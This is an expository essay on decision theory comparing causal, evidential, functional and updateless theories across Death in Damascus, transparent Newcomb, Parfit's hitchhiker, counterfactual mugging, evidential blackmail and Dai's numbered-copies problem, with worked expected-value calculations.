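Many of the problems for causal decision theory involve cases like Gibbard and Harper's Death in Damascus, in which Death will collect the agent tomorrow from whichever city he has predicted it will be in. Levinstein and Soares value survival at $1,000 and set the cost of travelling to Aleppo at $1. An agent that is 90% sure it will stay in Damascus is 90% sure that Death will be there. Its causal expected value is then 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 for staying and 0.9 × 1,000 − 1 = 899 for fleeing. But as the agent becomes more confident that it will flee, it also becomes more confident that Death will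 be in Aleppo, and the value of staying rises. For Joyce and Frank Arntzenius, the agent deliberates until the two values are equal, which happens when it is 50.05% confident of staying. An EDT agent compares 0 for staying with −1 for fleeing and stays in Damascus, as does an agent following the logical theory.

In Arif Ahmed's version, travel is free and the agent can pay a merchant $1 to let a truly random coin toss, which Death cannot foresee, choose the city. The agent is certain to die without the coin but has an even chance of living with it, worth 500 − 1 = 499. But a CDT agent treats Death's location as fixed while it imagines going to either city, so at least one city always looks worth 500 or more, and the agent declines the coin. Levinstein and Soares doubt that even committed causal theorists would really decline it, although they allow that some other version of CDT might buy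 it.

Levinstein and Soares add a third destination, Mount Olympus. Climbing it costs $1,001, and anyone who dies there gets a conversation with the gods worth $1,501. Dying on Olympus is therefore worth $500 and surviving there −$1, compared with $0 for dying in either city and $1,000 for surviving in one. Both cities have a higher payoff than Olympus wherever Death is, so every standard version of CDT forbids the climb. EDT and FDT agents climb and get $500, while CDT agents die in a city and get nothing. This is essentially Newcomb's problem again, with a reliable predictor set against a dominance argument, and a determined two-boxer can give the same answer as before. But the choice is starker, and Levinstein and Soares expect fewer people to side with dominance.

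Some of Ahmed's other cases have no predictor. In one, an agent is certain that determinism is true and must choose whether to raise its arm. Either way, it accepts a bet that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the actual laws of nature, guarantees that the agent will not raise its arm.

| | Proposition true | Proposition false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Don't raise arm | $1 | −$10 |

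The agent loses $1 if it raises its arm, because the proposition is then false, and wins $1 if it doesn't, because the proposition is then true. The other two cells can't occur. But the agent can't influence the laws or what happened yesterday, so CDT gives the proposition the same probability c under both acts. Raising the arm is then worth 11c − 1 and not raising it 11c − 10, so CDT recommends raising it. Kment thinks this is plainly wrong, since it amounts to betting that one isn't making the bet one is making.

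In Ahmed's second case, the agent must assert or deny a deterministic law that it firmly believes in, and all that matters is saying something true. Assertion is the sensible choice. But suppose the agent asserts the law and the law is true. If it had denied the law instead, with the same past, the law would have been false and the denial true. By the causal calculation, denial is therefore at least as good as assertion. Kment shows that causal theory can handle both bets if its counterfactuals hold the laws fixed and let the past vary. He then rewords the first bet so that the revised theory gets it wrong.

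Fusco (2023) defends CDT against a formal proof in Adam Elga's "Confessions of a Causal Decision Theorist". Fusco emphasises that laws of nature can act as predictors, and that CDT's ranking of acts may shift with what the agent expects to do, as in Death in Damascus.

Kment prefers a hybrid of EDT and CDT. An agent should evaluate each act by EDT on the assumption that facts outside its causal influence determine what it does, and by CDT on the assumption that they don't, then average the two values, weighted by its confidence in each assumption. In Ahmed's first bet the agent is certain of determinism, so the hybrid follows EDT and recommends keeping the arm down. The hybrid agrees with CDT about some Newcomblike problems but not others, so Kment has to restrict the dominance principle. He doesn't claim that the hybrid handles the other counterexamples in the literature.

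A logical theory seems well suited to the first bet. Whether yesterday's state and the laws guarantee a certain act depends partly on what the agent's algorithm returns when a brain in that state runs it. The agent could therefore suppose that the output, and so the proposition's truth value, is different without supposing that yesterday was different. But this supposition keeps the physical facts and changes what follows from them. Until someone explains how to do that consistently, the logical theory's verdict is only a plausible guess.

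## What changes when an agent does not update on what it observes?

The walker with the umbrella could choose one morning at a time because what she did under one sky didn't affect how her other mornings went. To put this in general terms, write P(x | π) for the probability of observing x under policy π, and u(x, π) for the expected utility after that observation. The policy is worth

$$V(\pi)=\sum_{x} P(x\mid\pi)\,u(x,\pi)$$

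For the walker, P(x | π) is the same under every policy, and u(x, π) depends only on π(x).

A predictor can make an agent that updates choose differently from one that doesn't in two ways. She can use her forecast of what the agent would do on seeing x to decide whether it sees x, so P(x | π) varies with the policy. She can also reward the agent after one observation for what it would have done after another, so u(x, π) depends on more than π(x). An agent that updates misses both effects because it considers only the observation it has made. An agent that doesn't update takes them into account because it compares policies by the sum of P(x | π)u(x, π) over all observations.

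In each of the four problems below, the two comparisons rank the options in opposite orders.

| Problem, and what the agent has observed | Option | Value after updating | Value before the observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent boxes: box B is full | take one | $1,000,000 | $990,010 |
| | take both | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker: safe in the city | pay | −$1,000 | −$10,990 |
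| | refuse | $0 | −$990,000 |
| Counterfactual mugging: the coin fell tails | pay | −$100 | $4,950 |
| | refuse | $0 | $0 |
| Evidential blackmail: the message has come | pay | −$100 million (for EDT) | −$100.2 million |
| | refuse | −$150 million (for EDT) | −$0.6 million |

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

In Drescher's variant of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor puts $1 million in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will leave behind the $1,000 in box A. She is right 99% of the time.

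Suppose an agent sees that box B is full. If it updates on this, it knows it will get $1,000,000 from taking one box or $1,001,000 from taking both. CDT and EDT both recommend taking both. For an EDT agent, the act is no longer evidence about the contents, because the agent can already see them.

Agents that would take both boxes rarely see a full one, however. The predictor usually forecasts them correctly and leaves them only the $1,000. An agent that would take a full box B alone, and would take the $1,000 if B were empty, usually gets the million:

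$$\text{would take both: } 0.99\times 1{,}000 + 0.01\times 1{,}001{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

$$\text{would take one if B is full: } 0.99\times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01\times 1{,}000 = 990{,}010$$

MacDermott and colleagues give the same two totals, but the footnote supporting the first miscalculates it by adding 99% of $1,000 to 1% of $1,000,000, which makes $10,990. An agent that takes both boxes when B is full gets $1,001,000, which brings the sum to $11,000. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for an agent that is unsure what it would do on seeing an empty box. If q is its probability of taking the $1,000 in that case, one-boxing on a full box is worth 990,000 + 10q and two-boxing is worth 10,010 + 990q. (They print the 10,010 as "$110,00".) With q = 1, these are the totals above.

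An FDT agent that sees a full box B therefore leaves the $1,000 behind. When it supposes that its algorithm returns "take both" on seeing a full box, it also supposes that the predictor probably foresaw this and left the box empty. It would make the same choice with a much less accurate predictor, because one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds about 50.03%.

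The exact wording of the forecast matters. In some versions, the predictor fills box B if she forecasts that the agent will take one box, with no mention of what the agent sees. An agent that takes one box only when B is empty would then falsify every forecast, so nobody could predict it with 99% accuracy. MacDermott and colleagues report that Christopher Meacham deals with this by forbidding such policies. They instead make the forecast depend on the agent's decision rule rather than its decision, as Drescher's wording already does. This works because there is always a fact about what the agent would do on seeing a full box, even if it never sees one.

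CDT and EDT agents would both bind themselves to one-boxing if offered the chance before the forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold. Blindfolded, it faces the ordinary Newcomb problem and takes one box. If the predictor knows about the blindfold, the agent expects $990,000, which is $979,000 more than it gets on average when it can see the money.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

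The philosopher Derek Parfit described an agent stranded in a desert. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a driver offers the agent a lift into the city if the agent will withdraw $1,000 on arrival and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, dying in the desert would be as bad as losing $1,000,000.

Once the agent is in the city, paying costs $1,000 and gains nothing, so CDT and EDT agents that have updated on their arrival refuse. They can work this out in the desert, so they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them there. If she acts on a forecast that is right 99% of the time, the two dispositions are worth

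$$\text{would pay: } 0.99\times(-1{,}000)+0.01\times(-1{,}000{,}000) = -10{,}990$$

$$\text{would refuse: } 0.99\times(-1{,}000{,}000)+0.01\times 0 = -990{,}000$$

Yudkowsky and Soares call this problem "precisely equivalent" to the one with transparent boxes, and the payoffs match once you add $1,001,000 to every outcome. A safe arrival with payment becomes $1,000,000, a safe arrival without payment becomes $1,001,000, and death becomes $1,000. The two totals become $990,010 and $11,000.

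Many people would nevertheless pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people focus on the most vivid detail of each story, which is death in the desert in the first and the money left in a box in the second, or that cheating someone who has saved your life feels wrong in a way that emptying a box doesn't. The moral explanation seems better, since gratitude is a reason to pay that is not counted in the dollar amounts.

 

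### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, imagines a perfectly honest predictor called Omega that tosses a fair coin. If the coin falls tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it falls heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The agent first learns of this arrangement when Omega reports that the coin fell tails and asks for the money.

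Before the toss, a disposition to pay is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, and a disposition to refuse is worth nothing. After tails, paying just loses $100. Nesov rules out the usual reasons to pay anyway. The agent will never meet Omega again, so it can't pay in the hope of future business. The coin is deterministic, so there is no large share of parallel worlds in which it landed heads and a counterpart of the agent is collecting $10,000. The agent also had no warning of the game, so it could not have signed a contract in advance with a penalty for refusing.

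UDT and FDT agents pay, but CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay because, having updated on tails, they give no weight to the case in which their willingness to pay earns anything. The calculation settles which act each theory leads to, but not whether paying is rational.

The mugging also shows that an agent can rank policies without being updateless. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Carlsmith asked for a case that distinguishes an agent that evaluates policies after updating from one that doesn't update, and Demski named this one. An agent that updates on tails and then compares the policies "pay on tails" and "refuse on tails" still values the first at −$100 and the second at $0, because it has already ruled out heads.

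Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* distinguishes updateful from updateless theories by the problems each can treat as fair. For an updateful logical theory such as TDT, a problem is fair if the payoff depends only on what the agent does given the observations it actually made. For an updateless theory, the payoff may also depend on what the agent would do given other observations. Counterfactual mugging is fair only in the wider sense, because if the coin falls heads, Omega pays according to what the agent would have done on tails.

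### Evidential blackmail

In the three problems so far, an agent does better if it is willing to give something up, but in Soares and Fallenstein's evidential blackmail problem it does better by refusing to pay. An artificial agent that trades on the stock market assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher known for her honesty finds out whether there is a scandal, and she can predict the agent perfectly from its source code. She sends it a message asking for $100 million if and only if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay on receiving the message, or there is a scandal and it won't pay. The message explains all of this except which case holds. Yudkowsky and Soares retell the story with termites and call it XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or".

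An EDT agent that has received the message reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, whereas if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays. But its payment has no influence on the scandal, and the researcher, who can foresee the payment, will send the message whenever there is no scandal. The two dispositions cost

$$\text{would pay: } 0.996\times 100 + 0.004\times 150 = 100.2 \text{ million}$$

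$$\text{would refuse: } 0.004\times 150 = 0.6 \text{ million}$$

An EDT agent that ranked policies without updating would refuse. Before the message arrives, the agent's policy is no evidence about the scandal, which has a probability of 0.4% whichever policy it chooses. The problem in this case comes from combining conditioning with updating.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that neither the tickle defence nor Jeffrey's ratification procedure helps the updateful EDT agent, because the agent pays even when it already knows that it will pay. It avoids paying only if it is so certain of refusing that it can't evaluate paying at all.

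CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay, but they imagine different things when they consider paying. If the agent has received the message and there is a scandal, a CDT agent imagines that it would still have received the message and suffered the scandal, and would also have lost $100 million. That would make the researcher wrong, although she is never wrong. An FDT agent imagines that the researcher would have foreseen the payment and never sent the message.

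### Six theories on one graph

MacDermott and colleagues apply the six theories in their scheme to three problems.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's dilemma against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Policy-EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
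| Policy-CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

The first two columns follow from the graph of Newcomb's problem with an added node, RULE, for the agent's decision rule. RULE has one arrow to ACT and another to PREDICTION through the predictor's method. Making the boxes transparent adds an arrow from PREDICTION to ACT, because the agent sees the result of the prediction before it acts.

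In the ordinary Newcomb problem, an EDT agent's act is evidence about its rule, and so about the prediction and the payoff. This indirect path favours taking one box. With transparent boxes, the agent has already conditioned on PREDICTION, so learning more about its rule can't change its estimate of the prediction. The observation therefore blocks the indirect path and leaves only the direct arrow from ACT to PAYOFF, which favours taking both boxes.

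A CDT agent takes two boxes in both columns, because intervening on ACT cuts the arrow from RULE and so removes the indirect path.

Under updateful FDT, setting the act also sets the rule, and through the rule the prediction, so the agent takes one box in the ordinary Newcomb problem. When the boxes are transparent, the agent conditions on PREDICTION, which blocks the path from the act to the prediction, as it does for an EDT agent.

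The three updateless theories start from RULE, which leads to PAYOFF through both ACT and PREDICTION. An agent following any of them doesn't condition on PREDICTION, so both paths stay open and it takes one box in both columns. Conditioning on the rule leads to the same choice as intervening on it, whether the agent treats the intervention as physical or logical, because the predictor bases her forecast on the rule.

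CDT and policy-CDT differ even in the ordinary problem, where there is nothing to observe, because policy-CDT also ranks rules instead of acts. An intervention on RULE is upstream of the forecast, while an intervention on ACT isn't.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent observes nothing that could block a path, so each updateless theory agrees with its updateful counterpart. Conditioning on the agent's own act or rule gives evidence about what its copy does, so both evidential theories lead to cooperation. Intervening on the act or rule affects what the copy does under logical causation but not under physical causation, so both functional theories lead to cooperation and both causal theories lead to defection.

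In evidential blackmail, SCANDAL and PREDICTION both have arrows to MESSAGE, and they are independent until the agent sees the message. Seeing it links them, because anyone who knows that the message came can infer one from the other. Updating therefore opens a path from the EDT agent's act to the scandal, whereas with transparent boxes it closed a path to the prediction. Dropping the update changes EDT's answer in both problems, because it closes the first path and reopens the second.

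### Can the observation change with the supposition?

Writers on LessWrong generally say that TDT pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. But updateful FDT, which Demski more or less equates with TDT, takes both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Since the two problems differ only in their labels, these claims appear to conflict.

The conflict comes from a gap in the TDT formula, which contains both OBS = x and true(ALG(x) = a). In the hitchhiker problem, OBS = x means the agent has arrived in the city. But whether it arrives depends on the driver's forecast, which depends on what the algorithm returns. The formula doesn't specify whether the arrival stays fixed when the agent supposes a different output.

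If the agent holds its arrival fixed, it compares −$1,000 with $0 and refuses to pay, which corresponds to taking both transparent boxes. If the arrival can change, the agent uses its observation only to identify the input on which its algorithm is running. It supposes that refusing would probably have left it in the desert, so it compares −$10,990 with −$990,000 and pays. Those who say that TDT pays use the second reading, while MacDermott and colleagues use the first.

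Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for the transparent boxes has the same gap. It includes OBS = full, but their calculation for one-boxing counts the 1% of cases in which box B is empty. If they had held the observation fixed, they would have compared $1,000,000 with $1,001,000, and their FDT agent would have taken both boxes. Their discussion makes clear that they mean the observation to vary, so the extra condition looks like an oversight.

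TDT isn't fully updateless even if it lets the observation vary. Omega's coin doesn't depend on the agent's algorithm, so an agent that has updated on tails keeps tails fixed whatever it supposes about its algorithm.

| What the logical agent keeps fixed | Transparent boxes | Hitchhiker | Mugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| everything it has observed | two boxes | refuse | refuse |
| only observed facts that don't depend on its algorithm | one box | pay | refuse |
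| nothing it has observed | one box | pay | pay |

The middle row matches TDT's reputation for paying the driver and refusing the mugger. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* says that TDT's answer to the mugging "seems undefined", although it adds that Yudkowsky has argued for paying if the game recurs. For a single game, however, the answer is defined, because TDT refuses on either reading of its formula.

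In evidential blackmail, an updateful logical agent's choice depends on whether it updates before or after supposing what its algorithm returns. If it first supposes that its algorithm returns "pay" and then conditions on the message, the message proves that there is no scandal in the supposed world, so the agent reaches the same figures as an EDT agent and pays. If it updates first, and then keeps its estimate of the scandal fixed because the scandal doesn't depend on its algorithm, paying only costs money and it refuses. MacDermott and colleagues say that updateful FDT and EDT "intuitively disagree" about this problem, which is true only if the FDT agent updates first. But in Pearl's usual notation, which they use, an observation written beside a do operation applies after the intervention, so an agent following their formula for updateful FDT literally would pay. The order makes no difference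 to a CDT agent, because its act doesn't affect what it has already seen.

### Gains in every branch, and gains that one branch pays for

Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes two kinds of case in which not updating raises expected utility. In all-upside cases, the agent does better in the same situation in which it has to choose. His example is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to work out the predictor's forecast before choosing. In mixed-upside cases, such as the counterfactual mugging, the benefit goes to a possible self that the agent no longer believes is real.

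One commenter objected that the gains go to other possible selves in both kinds of case. The commenter saw a different distinction: the person being mugged exists whatever she does, whereas the agent that simulates its predictor can act so that its apparent situation never arises. Demski agreed and restated his distinction in terms of commitments. A commitment in an all-upside case rules out some possible worlds and definitely improves the result, while in a mixed-upside case it is a gamble.

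Going through the four problems branch by branch shows where each one belongs.

| Problem | Branch | Best policy without updating | The alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent boxes | forecast right (99%) | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| | forecast wrong (1%) | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Hitchhiker | forecast right (99%) | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| | forecast wrong (1%) | −$1,000,000 | $0 |
| Mugging | heads (50%) | $10,000 | $0 |
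| | tails (50%) | −$100 | $0 |
| Evidential blackmail | no scandal (99.6%) | $0 | −$100 million |
| | scandal (0.4%) | −$150 million | −$150 million |

Evidential blackmail is the only case in which the better policy does at least as well as the alternative in every branch. The same would be true of the transparent boxes and the hitchhiker if the predictor were perfect. With a 1% error rate they are gambles too, though at very good odds. An agent willing to pay the driver sometimes dies in the desert because the driver wrongly predicts that it won't pay.

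Yudkowsky and Soares describe another kind of blackmail. A blackmailer has a program that will publish secrets, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless the agent sends her $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Once it is running, CDT and EDT agents pay. If she predicts perfectly, an agent that would refuse never receives the threat. If she mistakenly threatens such an agent 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, compared with $1,000 for paying. An FDT agent therefore still refuses, even when the program is running and refusing will cost it $1,000,000. If the error rate is above 0.1%, it pays.

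The agent's prior probabilities matter much more when a policy gains in some outcomes and loses in others. In evidential blackmail, refusing is better whatever probability the agent gives to the scandal, short of certainty. In the mugging, paying is better only if the agent's prior probability of heads is above about 1%. Commenters on *Counterfactual Mugging* proposed No-mega, an opponent that gives $10,000 to agents who would have refused Omega. If an agent will meet No-mega with probability p and otherwise Omega, a disposition to pay Omega is worth $4,950(1 − p) and a disposition to refuse is worth $10,000p. Refusing is better once p exceeds about 33%. No-mega still matters after Omega turns up, because Omega's arrival is an observation and a fully updateless agent doesn't update on it. In his conversation with Open Philanthropy, Demski called the choice of prior a basic problem for UDT.

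An agent could have one kind of updatelessness without the other. Demski mentions an earlier proposal, asymptotic decision theory, that handles only the all-upside cases. He doubts that any natural theory would handle only the mixed-upside cases, and notes that ranking policies from the prior handles both. Still, he thinks an agent may need two mechanisms. In an all-upside case it only has to recognise the better strategy, whereas a mixed-upside case requires a trade-off between branches. That trade-off is harder to define when an unknown mathematical fact takes the place of the coin flip.

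### Where not updating makes no difference

An updateless agent can still respond to what it sees, since its policy may assign different actions to different observations. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* likewise says that an agent will let a later action depend on later information if its prior favours that, and won't if it expects others to exploit the dependence. Soares and Fallenstein observe that the best policy is usually to respond to observations exactly as an updateful agent would. An updateless agent can always adopt that policy, but when a different policy is best, an updateful agent can't always follow it.

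An agent that updates and one that does not must agree if both conditions from the walker's case hold. Most everyday decisions meet these conditions, at least approximately.

The updating and non-updating versions of a theory also agree when there is nothing to observe. MacDermott and colleagues extend this to games in normal form, which represent each player as making a single choice that doesn't depend on any observation. If two copies of an agent play such a game against each other, not updating won't change what they do, whatever the payoffs. Writing a game in this form can hide a disagreement, though. Suppose the four policies for the transparent boxes are listed as four possible moves, and the agent must pick one before the forecast. It then has no observation to update on, and even a CDT agent will pick a policy that takes one box when B is full.

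## When does choosing a policy differ from choosing an action without updating?

An agent can stop updating on its observation, rank policies instead of actions, do both, or do neither. MacDermott and colleagues count an agent as updateless only if it does both.

| | Updates on the observation | Doesn't update |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks actions | CDT, EDT, TDT | UDT1, FDT (action version) |
| Ranks policies | no named theory | UDT1.1, FDT (policy version), policy-CDT, policy-EDT |

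### Ranking policies after updating

An agent that has updated on x uses only one entry of the policy it picks, π(x). Two policies that agree on x usually get the same value, because the agent has ruled out the observations on which they differ. For example, a walker who has seen cloud gives 7 to both policies that take the umbrella under cloud and 5 to both that leave it, so ranking the four policies leads to the same choice as ranking the two actions. This is why MacDermott and colleagues found it hard to construct a sensible problem in which ranking policies after updating changes the choice.

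The choice can change only if what the agent would do after some other observation still matters in the world it now knows it is in. This happens, for example, if a copy of the agent in the same world has made that observation.

### Ranking actions without updating

When the walker stopped updating on her observation and changed nothing else, she left her umbrella at home under black cloud. To avoid this, she needs to suppose something about what she does *if* she sees cloud, and it isn't obvious how an evidential agent can condition on that.

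The forum post *conditioning on conditionals* illustrates the difficulty using an example with two observations and two actions, where each of the four combinations has probability 1/4. Suppose the agent conditions on "if I see x₁, I do a₁", understood as ruling out the combination of x₁ with a₂. The other three combinations then have probability 1/3 each, so the probability of seeing x₁ drops from 1/2 to 1/3. But supposing how it would respond to x₁ seems to give the agent no reason to think x₁ less likely.

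The post argues for a different calculation. Among the distributions Q that make a₁ nearly certain given x₁, the agent finds the one closest to its prior P, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_i P(i)\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$, and then takes the limit as the probability of a₁ given x₁ approaches 1. The combination of x₁ with a₁ gets probability 1/2 and the two combinations with x₂ keep 1/4 each, so x₁ is as likely as before. But with this calculation the agent can never think that its response to an observation affects its chance of making that observation, which is the wrong result for the transparent boxes. The post suggests conditioning on the response of every instance of the agent at once, including the one in the predictor's head, but describes this as unsatisfying too, because the agent would have to know in advance where all its copies are.

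UDT1 ranks single actions without updating, yet it takes one transparent box and pays the counterfactual mugger. It is not a clear counterexample to the claim that an agent needs both changes, because it already goes part of the way from choosing acts to choosing policies. Its supposition, true(ALG(x) = a), fixes one entry of the agent's policy, and the agent has to estimate the others. In the mugging, only the response to tails affects the payoff. With the transparent boxes, the response to an empty box changes the totals a little but never their order. UDT1 can therefore handle both problems without fixing the rest of the policy.

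### Dai's numbered copies

In 2010 Dai published a problem where choosing an action without updating isn't enough. Omega copies an agent and tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each then chooses A or B without talking to the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10. Otherwise they get nothing.

A UDT1 agent that receives the number 1 supposes that its algorithm returns A on input 1, then has to work out what the algorithm would return on input 2. If it concludes that the other copy would also say A, then by symmetry the other copy would also match an answer of B, and both options are worth $0. If it concludes that the other copy would say the opposite, both options are worth $10. The options tie either way, so the agent might as well say A. The copy with the number 2 reasons the same way and also says A, so neither gets anything.

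Dai had previously described UDT1 as if it found the best policy. He had assumed that choosing the best output for each input would produce the best policy, because UDT1 accounts for the logical correlations between its instances. He thought TDT had the same fault but wasn't sure.

A UDT1.1 agent puts its number aside and ranks the four possible policies.

| Answer on 1 | Answer on 2 | Each copy gets |
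|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two rows still tie, but both copies have the same list and break the tie in the same way, say in favour of "A on 1, B on 2". Each then looks up its own number, and they give different answers. Breaking ties in the same way helps the UDT1.1 copies because they are choosing between policies, whereas it made the UDT1 copies fail because they were choosing between answers. In McAllister's notation, the probability M(X,Y,E) becomes M(f,E), where f is a map from all inputs to outputs. The agent no longer has to guess what it would do on other inputs, because f specifies it.

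Some readers answered Dai that the problem is easy because 1 goes naturally with A and 2 with B. Dai agreed that people can find a winning answer, but he wanted to know whether a general algorithm could reach one by reasoning about logical correlation alone. Having each copy toss a separate fair coin would not be enough, since their choices would match half the time and they would average $5.

Updating makes no difference to any of this. An agent that learns it is number 1 knows that number 2 also exists and that number 2's answer still affects the money. If it ranks policies after this update, supposing that both copies follow each policy in turn, it gets the same four values as in the table. So this is a case where ranking policies after updating does differ from ranking actions after updating. For an agent that uses logical counterfactuals, the mugging and the numbered copies together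 separate all four combinations:

| Logical agent | Counterfactual mugging | Numbered copies |
|---|---|---|
| ranks actions, updates | refuse | may both say A |
| ranks policies, updates | refuse | different answers |
| ranks actions, doesn't update | pay | may both say A |
| ranks policies, doesn't update | pay | different answers |

Dai claimed to have fixed the problem only for agents with the same source code and the same preferences. Two different programs given the labels ♠ and ♣ may order them differently, and then they can't rely on a shared tie-break. Different preferences are a harder problem, because the players have no common ranking of policies to maximise. Dai described a game in which two players again get nothing if they choose alike, but if one plays C and the other D, the C player gets 4 and the D player 5. Each would prefer to play D, and Dai could see no principled way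 for them to decide between the two good outcomes.

### Could better assumptions rescue UDT1?

McAllister replied that the fault needn't lie in UDT1. Dai leaves the workings of M open, so the agent can be given an M that lets it win. Copy 1 could assume that copy 2 will say B whatever copy 1 says, and copy 2 could assume that copy 1 will say A whatever copy 2 says. Copy 1 then prefers A and copy 2 prefers B, so both assumptions are correct and the copies collect the money while still running UDT1.

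Nesov called this cheating. A suitable M can make a UDT1 agent do anything in any problem, including the worst possible thing, so showing that some M leads to the right answer proves little. McAllister then proposed three conditions on M that don't mention winning. The agent must be certain what would follow from each answer. It must be right about what its actual answer will earn. It must be right about what would have happened if someone had tampered with its output on this one input and left the rest of the algorithm alone. He worked through the cases and found only two functions that met all three. One makes copy 1 say A and copy 2 say B, the other does the reverse, and both win.

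Nesov still objected that M is meant to be a general method for working out consequences from the programs involved. He thought a reasonable M should be uncertain between the two functions, since nothing in the problem favours either. Dai also doubted that McAllister had answered the objection, and asked whether the approach would extend to games between different players.

I think Nesov is right about what is missing, although McAllister's agents do win. Someone still has to choose between the two surviving functions and install the same one in both copies. McAllister suggested the builder could break the tie by a rule such as alphabetical order. But that builder is choosing what the algorithm does on both inputs together, which is the step UDT1.1 adds. UDT1 can carry out a coordinated policy once its assumptions contain one, but that doesn't explain how the agent finds that policy.

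### When every action is best but the policy isn't

McAllister's conditions also allow bad policies in other problems. *Updateless Decision Theory* describes an agent that sees the result of a coin toss and then asks for either $10 or $20. The experimenter simulates what the agent would have asked for if the coin had landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two requests differ. Asking for $20 on both results earns $20, but the conditions also allow the policy of asking for $10 on both, which earns only $10.

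Suppose a UDT1 agent has seen heads and believes that, whatever it does on heads, it would ask for $20 on tails with probability p. Asking for $20 is then worth 20p and asking for $10 is worth 10(1 − p), so it asks for $20 only if p is above 1/3. An agent that is sure it would ask for $10 on tails therefore asks for $10 on heads. The same reasoning leads it to ask for $10 on tails, so its belief is correct. It satisfies all three of McAllister's conditions but earns half of what it could. UDT1.1 compares the four policies and asks for $20 on both heads and tails.

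One can treat the agent's possible selves, one for each observation, as players in a game with a shared utility function. A set of moves is a Nash equilibrium if no player can do better by changing only its own move. The best policy is always an equilibrium, since no change can improve it. But other equilibria can exist, such as asking for $10 on both results, and an agent that considers changing only one move at a time has no reason to leave them.

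This can't happen if the value of a policy splits into separate terms:

$$V(\pi)=c+\sum_x f_x(\pi(x))$$

Here c is a constant and each $f_x$ depends only on what the agent does when it sees x. The agent maximises the sum by maximising each term separately, so it can choose one action at a time and still get the best policy.

The walker's problem and the mugging both have this form. In the mugging, V depends only on the response to tails. UDT1 has to evaluate whole policies only when the value of one response depends on the other responses.

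### The cost of ranking policies

With k actions and n observations, there are $k^n$ policies. An agent that can treat each observation separately makes only nk evaluations. For two actions and 20 observations, it makes 40 evaluations, compared with 1,048,576 possible policies.

The number of policies grows much faster if the agent acts repeatedly and can respond to everything it has seen so far. Suppose it makes one of two observations at each step and has two actions. Over five steps, it can face 31 histories of fewer than five observations, which gives more than two billion policies. Over ten steps, there are 1,023 such histories, and the number of policies has 308 digits.

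In general, no search method can find the right policy by trial without checking every policy. For any policy, someone could construct an environment that rewards the agent only if it follows exactly that policy in every conceivable situation. UDT1.1 also needs a prior detailed enough to specify how each policy would turn out. A real agent therefore has to exploit some structure in its environment.

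### UDT1.01

UDT1.01, proposed in 2024, is an attempt to stay close to UDT1 by assuming such structure. A policy here assigns probabilities to actions. An environment is *locally affine* if, after any history, the probability of the next observation is a constant plus a weighted sum of the policy's action probabilities. Changing what the agent does in one situation then shifts the probability of that observation by an amount that doesn't depend on what it does elsewhere. One can therefore describe the environment by how much each situation influences each other situation. In the ten-step example, this means about a million pairs of histories, far fewer than the number of policies.

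These measures of influence also help with a worry about choosing a policy at the start, when the agent knows least. The agent can compare its chance of reaching a situation with the influence that its action there has on the first observation. If the chance is much greater than the influence, the action's ordinary results will usually matter more than its effect on the first observation. This is a rough guide, because the full calculation adds up the action's influence on many earlier situations.

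Even in a locally affine environment, though, the best action can depend on the rest of the policy, because the agent's *expected utility* may not be affine. In the Surprise Game, the agent can take a safe 0.5 or fight a monster. It gets 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if the monster is ready. The monster is ready with the same probability p that the agent fights. The expected utility is

$$0.5(1-p)+p(1-p)=0.5+0.5p-p^2$$

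Fighting for certain gives 0 and playing safe for certain gives 0.5, but fighting a quarter of the time gives 9/16. Each probability in the game is a linear function of p, the probability of fighting, but the expected payoff includes a p² term because the agent's disposition to fight affects both whether there is a fight and how it goes.

UDT1.01 handles this by estimating its current policy, working out whether doing slightly more of an action would raise expected utility, and then taking the action that comes out best. In the Surprise Game, the slope of expected utility is 0.5 − 2p, so the agent fights if it thinks p is below 1/4 and plays safe if it thinks p is above 1/4. If it predicts its own behaviour well, its estimate of p should settle near 1/4, and it will fight about a quarter of the time.

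The numbered copies show how this could replace a full search. If the agent estimates its chance of saying A at exactly 1/2 for both numbers, neither copy has a reason to lean either way. But if the two estimates differ at all, repeated small improvements widen the gap until the copies give opposite answers. This works less well in the $10-or-$20 problem, where leaning towards $20 after one result helps only if the agent's chance of asking for $20 after the other result is above 1/3. An agent that starts below 1/3 on both results will drift to $10.

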